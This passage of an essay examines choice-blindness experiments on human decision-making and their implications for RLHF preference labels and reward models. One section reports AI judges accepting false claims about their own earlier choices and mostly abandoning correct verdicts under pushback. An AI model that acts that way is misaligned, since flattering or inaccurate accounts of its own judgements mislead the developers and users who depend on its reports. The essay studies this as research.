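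These people may not have been wrong about their reasons. Suppose they examined the stockings from left to right and the last pair felt softest to them. Position would then have influenced which pair felt softest, but "it felt softer" would still be a true report of why they picked it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the study fails at least one of their criteria for testing whether people are aware of an influence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

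Swaps avoid part of this difficulty, because a reason that fits only the rejected face, like the earrings one man praised, can't have been the real reason for the choice. It is harder to say what this implies about rounds without a swap. Johansson takes the strong view in his thesis that "confabulation could be seen to be the norm", and that anyone who thinks ordinary reasons are truthful has to argue for it. The main support for this view is that explanations sound alike with and without a swap.

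Johansson and colleagues tested the similarity more thoroughly in 2006, using new recordings from 80 people. The experimenter kept some participants talking for up to a minute by nodding and asking follow-up questions. Their explanations averaged 97 words, which eases the concern that the answers in the 2005 experiment were too short to differ. The researchers compared 163 explanations that followed undetected swaps with 228 ordinary ones. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and many other features, and used a statistical technique to measure how similar the explanations were in meaning.

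The only two differences found between swapped and ordinary explanations were in the longer ones, where people used slightly fewer nouns after a swap (7.8% of words against 8.9%) and fewer positive adjectives (3.7% against 4.7%). With more than 30 measures, a couple of differences this size could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared in the 2005 recordings. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

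The explanations therefore seem very similar, but this doesn't show that the ordinary ones are false, because true and false accounts often sound alike. The researchers mention that untrained people are close to chance at telling lies from truths by language alone, and that software gets only about 60–65% right. Similarly, someone who remembers their reasons and someone who makes them up would both talk about eyes, hair and smiles, because that's what there is to say about a face. The evidence supports the limited claim Johansson and colleagues made in their reply to Moore and Haggard, that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decisions.

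### Can people learn to catch the swap?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the Lund photographs but changed the procedure for one of each person's three swaps. The experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant about how they had chosen before letting them see it. The experimenter steered them away from general justifications and asked what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling at the moment of choice. Participants caught 80% of the swaps with this help, but without it they did about as badly as the participants in Lund.

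Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, as Nisbett and Wilson claimed, but can gain access to the process with guidance. Their result doesn't fully support the second claim. Someone who has just described a face in detail has a fresh memory to compare with the photograph, so they should catch the swap whether or not they know why they chose that face. The experiment is better evidence that people can retrieve the original choice when something prompts them to, which fits the recall results of Sagana and colleagues.

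### Working out one's preference from the answer

If people don't retrieve their reasons, they may work them out as an onlooker would, reasoning that they are holding this photograph, so they must have liked it, and the earrings are nice. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, people learn their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. Johansson gives a similar account of his participants: "They took the card, so they must have wanted it." He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that beliefs and desires are interpretations that help us make sense of behaviour, not separate objects in the brain.

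Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, under conditions that normally move writers towards the view they have argued for. Their opinions did move, but when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same opinion then. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

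According to a related theory, people may have had no settled preference to discover. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while being asked, instead of recalling one they already had. Self-perception theory explains how people find out what they prefer, which is a separate question, so both theories could be true of the same choice.

These theories explain things that poor memory doesn't. Forgetting would account for people's failure to object, but someone who had merely forgotten might hesitate or say they couldn't remember. If people infer their preference from the result, that would explain why they give fluent reasons that suit the new picture and come to like it more afterwards. It would also explain why they can miss a change and still recall the original, since the answer in front of them is the easiest evidence to use until someone tells them not to trust it. Sagana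 and colleagues suggest instead that people find it uncomfortable to endorse someone else's choice, so they talk themselves into it, and they can recall the original again once they learn of the trick and the discomfort goes away. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

People can't be inferring everything they say from the result. The participant who held a photograph of a solemn woman and said she had smiled didn't get this from the photograph. Preferences don't seem to be wholly constructed either. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people still favoured their original picks about 16 days later, by about as much whether or not there had been a swap. Only 25 people came back, so the evidence is rough, but they seem to have had a stable preference that grew temporarily stronger when they explained a real choice and weaker when they explained a false one.

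## What it means for AI trained on human preferences

Companies train chatbots on people's stated preferences, collected on a large scale. If people often defend choices they never made, some of that data may be less trustworthy than it looks. Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that this is a serious problem, based on experiments with human raters, AI judges and deliberately damaged data.

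### From preference labels to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

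P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't require people to be consistent. Someone who prefers A 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports 68% agreement, for ten people who judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Some of the other answers may have been ties. So people disagree with themselves quite often even when nobody swaps their choices.

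### Swapping raters' choices

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, Wu asked for reasons on a new page that no longer showed the two responses side by side. In six of these rounds, the page showed the response the rater had chosen. In the other four, it showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

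The 50 raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 raters reported none. Two AI systems did the scoring, and they counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that this wasn't the response they had picked. Complaining that the response was bad didn't count. The two systems agreed on every case, as one would expect with such a simple rule. But the rule misses anyone who noticed and didn't say so, and nine people who had reported nothing described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

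AI systems also judged which response each explanation was about, and Wu checked their classifications:

| What the explanation described | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the rater had originally picked | 69 |
| The swapped response | 42 |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 |
| The swap itself | 18 |

One rater had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The page showed them an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised its accuracy. Another rater praised the response on the page for its detail on what Columbus wanted to do, but that detail was only in the response they had picked.

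Wu takes the 69 explanations that fit the original choice as a sign of implicit detection. A simpler possibility is that these people had a reason in mind when they clicked and typed it without reading the page. They had just read both responses, and they could tell from the heading what they were looking at. In that case they missed the swap, but their reasons could be genuine. Only 42 of the 200 swaps, or 21%, led to explanations that clearly belong to the rejected response.

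The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels on just 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Wu suggests that many labels may be unstable. However, the raters and the original annotators were different people, who may want different things from a chatbot or may not have taken equal care. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original annotators only about 63% of the time, so these pairs seem hard to agree on anyway.

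### Does an unnoticed swap spoil a label?

Choice blindness doesn't corrupt preference labels in an ordinary pipeline, because the platform stores the label when the rater clicks and nobody swaps anything. Wu's swaps came after the click, when the correct label already existed, so the 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether raters who said nothing noticed the swap, because the pipeline receives the same corrupted signal either way. But that assumes something else has already corrupted the label. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation collects only the choice, and that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen.

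The risk is greater when developers rely on people looking back at their choices. Written reasons are the clearest case, since a developer who trains on them may teach a model considerations that played no part in the choice. Edits have a similar problem, because a rater asked to improve a draft they didn't choose may well do so without objecting.

Confirmation screens are a weak safeguard for the same reason. Labels sometimes go wrong after the judgement. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, where correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. It took months before someone found the bug by manual inspection. If a similar bug altered human labels, raters asked "is this what you chose?" might not notice.

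Interviews about people's values are probably the most vulnerable to choice blindness. If a chatbot interviews someone, summarises their views and asks them to approve the summary, the approved summary becomes the data. In the American election study, nearly everyone accepted such a summary even though it was based on altered answers.

Swaps could also change what people like, and so affect their later labels. In the face experiments, people's preferences shifted this way when they saw the same faces again, but raters seldom see the same pair twice. To affect later labels, the shift would have to spread to new pairs, for example from defending one long response to liking long responses in general. Wu didn't test for this.

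### AI judges told they chose the other response

Developers often use AI models in place of human raters. Wu tested fifteen such models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are for an earlier generation of models than those available in late 2026.

Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Six models caught nearly every false claim with or without the reasoning, although Wu writes in the abstract that removing it makes blindness surge from near zero to over 50%.

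In another condition, Wu told the models correctly what they had chosen, then said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time (a coding error spoiled the condition for two others). Giving in to pressure isn't choice blindness, since Wu hadn't misinformed the models about their choice. Such pressure also matters less for judges that give one verdict and get no reply.

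The comparison with people is loose because a person has to remember their choice, whereas a model's earlier answer is still in the transcript it is processing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that a standard language model's state depends on the text so far, and that a later question changes this state. A model's explanation of its choice therefore need not match any reason that existed when it chose.

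Changing the transcript itself would be closer to the card trick. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using a model that had to decide which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model corrected it 74.5% of the time, while it changed 8.8% of its real answers. So it kept about a quarter of the planted answers, even though they were obviously wrong. It would probably keep a planted preference more often, since there is no correct answer to check it against.

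Preference labels can change if a judge's original verdict depends on how the responses are presented, so this matters more for them than a swap made after the verdict, which leaves the labels unchanged. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) includes a test of two newer judges on research ideas, with the order of the options reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict at least 89% of the time on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so at least 80.3% of the time. On significance and clarity, Claude gave the same verdict only 72–76% of the time.

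### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on the result. As more labels were flipped, the reward margin, which is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, shrank. It halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). But accuracy, the share of test pairs where the model scores the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%.

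Suppose people truly prefer A to B 80% of the time, and a fraction e of the labels get flipped. The share of labels favouring A is then (1 − e) × 0.8 + e × 0.2, or e + (1 − 2e) × 0.8.

| Flip rate (e) | Share of labels favouring A | Score gap that fits this share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so accuracy can hold up while the gap shrinks. In this example the gap halves at a flip rate of about 22%. But the formula never puts the halving point above 25%, so it doesn't fully account for Gemma's 32.6%. Real reward models generalise across pairs instead of fitting each one separately.

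Other experiments also suggest that random errors do limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered benchmark accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), learning followed the same trend with a third of the labels wrong, though it probably takes more comparisons for the errors to average out.

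A smaller gap can still matter, because other errors in the scores can more easily outweigh it. Wu had the models trained on flipped labels pick the best of up to 64 responses, and the picks got worse as the flip rate rose. At 50% they were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. The models' scores for their picks still rose as they had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who looked only at those scores would therefore not see that the picks were poor.

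Labeling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped preference labels based on features of the responses, such as their length. With 10% of labels flipped, the accuracy of a standard training method fell from 68.2% to 61.8%. Even when the overall flip rate is low, most labels for a particular kind of pair can be wrong, and the model then learns the wrong order for those pairs.

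Wu also found that errors do more damage when they fall on close calls. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is partly because each pair has a training weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded label. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, p is close to 1 for correctly labelled clear pairs, so they have little further effect. For close calls p is around 0.5, so they continue to shape the finer distinctions, and wrong labels train the model to get those backwards. A small error in the scores is also enough to put a close pair in the wrong order.

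This explanation is incomplete, because a reversed clear pair has a p near 0 and so should pull hardest. Perhaps the remaining correct labels outweigh it, but Wu doesn't show this.

The repeat judgements after three days suggest that real raters are less reliable on close calls, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats such errors as more realistic than uniform noise. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and real raters make far fewer errors than that.

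### What developers could do about it

One option is to treat wrong labels as noise and correct for them. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater forms a true preference, which distraction or tampering may then flip. They estimate how likely each label is to be flipped and use that estimate in training. When 40% of labels were flipped, their method reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the standard one. The test somewhat favoured their method, which looked for patterns in response length, because the simulated flips partly depended on length. But their method also did better when no flips were added.

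Treating errors in preference data as noise suits a swap or a software bug, where the rater made a real choice and the record is wrong. It is less suitable if the rater had no preference, or constructed one on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and that removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random noise wouldn't lean in one direction like this. Part of the pattern may be an artefact, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A richer noise model could also include each annotator's leanings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models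 exist, but argue that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a biased one.

A second option is to change how developers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare the paths of a vehicle in a grid game. People could judge a path by the points it had collected so far or by how good its decisions were overall. The researchers tried to get people to use one standard or the other by showing them the relevant numbers, training them, or rewording the question. Showing the numbers and training both worked well, but rewording worked only in some cases. Training carried over to a different game for the points standard but not for the decisions standard.

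The main objection is that people can learn to give answers that fit an algorithm's assumptions without those answers being any closer to what they want. In the grid game, the researchers told people what was worth points, but nobody can do that for a chatbot's advice on a divorce. Developers can still improve how they ask for preferences without imposing a standard. Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, checking their consistency, and having them state their criteria before they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would take little extra work and help developers identify which labels to trust less. The face experiments offer some support for asking about criteria early, since people caught most swaps when they had described their choice first.

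In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In their view, people construct preferences by evaluating options against values such as honesty or helpfulness and weighing those values against each other, though sometimes they can't weigh them. A preference label records the resulting choice but not the reasons for it. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

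Developers would still have to ask people which standards they endorse, and choice blindness affects stated reasons at least as much as choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a reason can justify an action even if it didn't cause it. The man who praised the earrings may sincerely think that earrings are a good reason to prefer a photograph. But many people in the moral survey argued against their own original views, so a sincere justification doesn't establish which standards someone endorses. Negotiation may help because it takes place over time, among people who can object when the text changes.

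Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that using AI systems changes people's preferences, and they want developers to keep those changes within limits that people endorse on reflection. The swap experiments suggest that asking people for this endorsement isn't enough, since people also endorse and explain positions that someone else has swapped for their own. A better test would be to ask them again later, without showing them their earlier answers.
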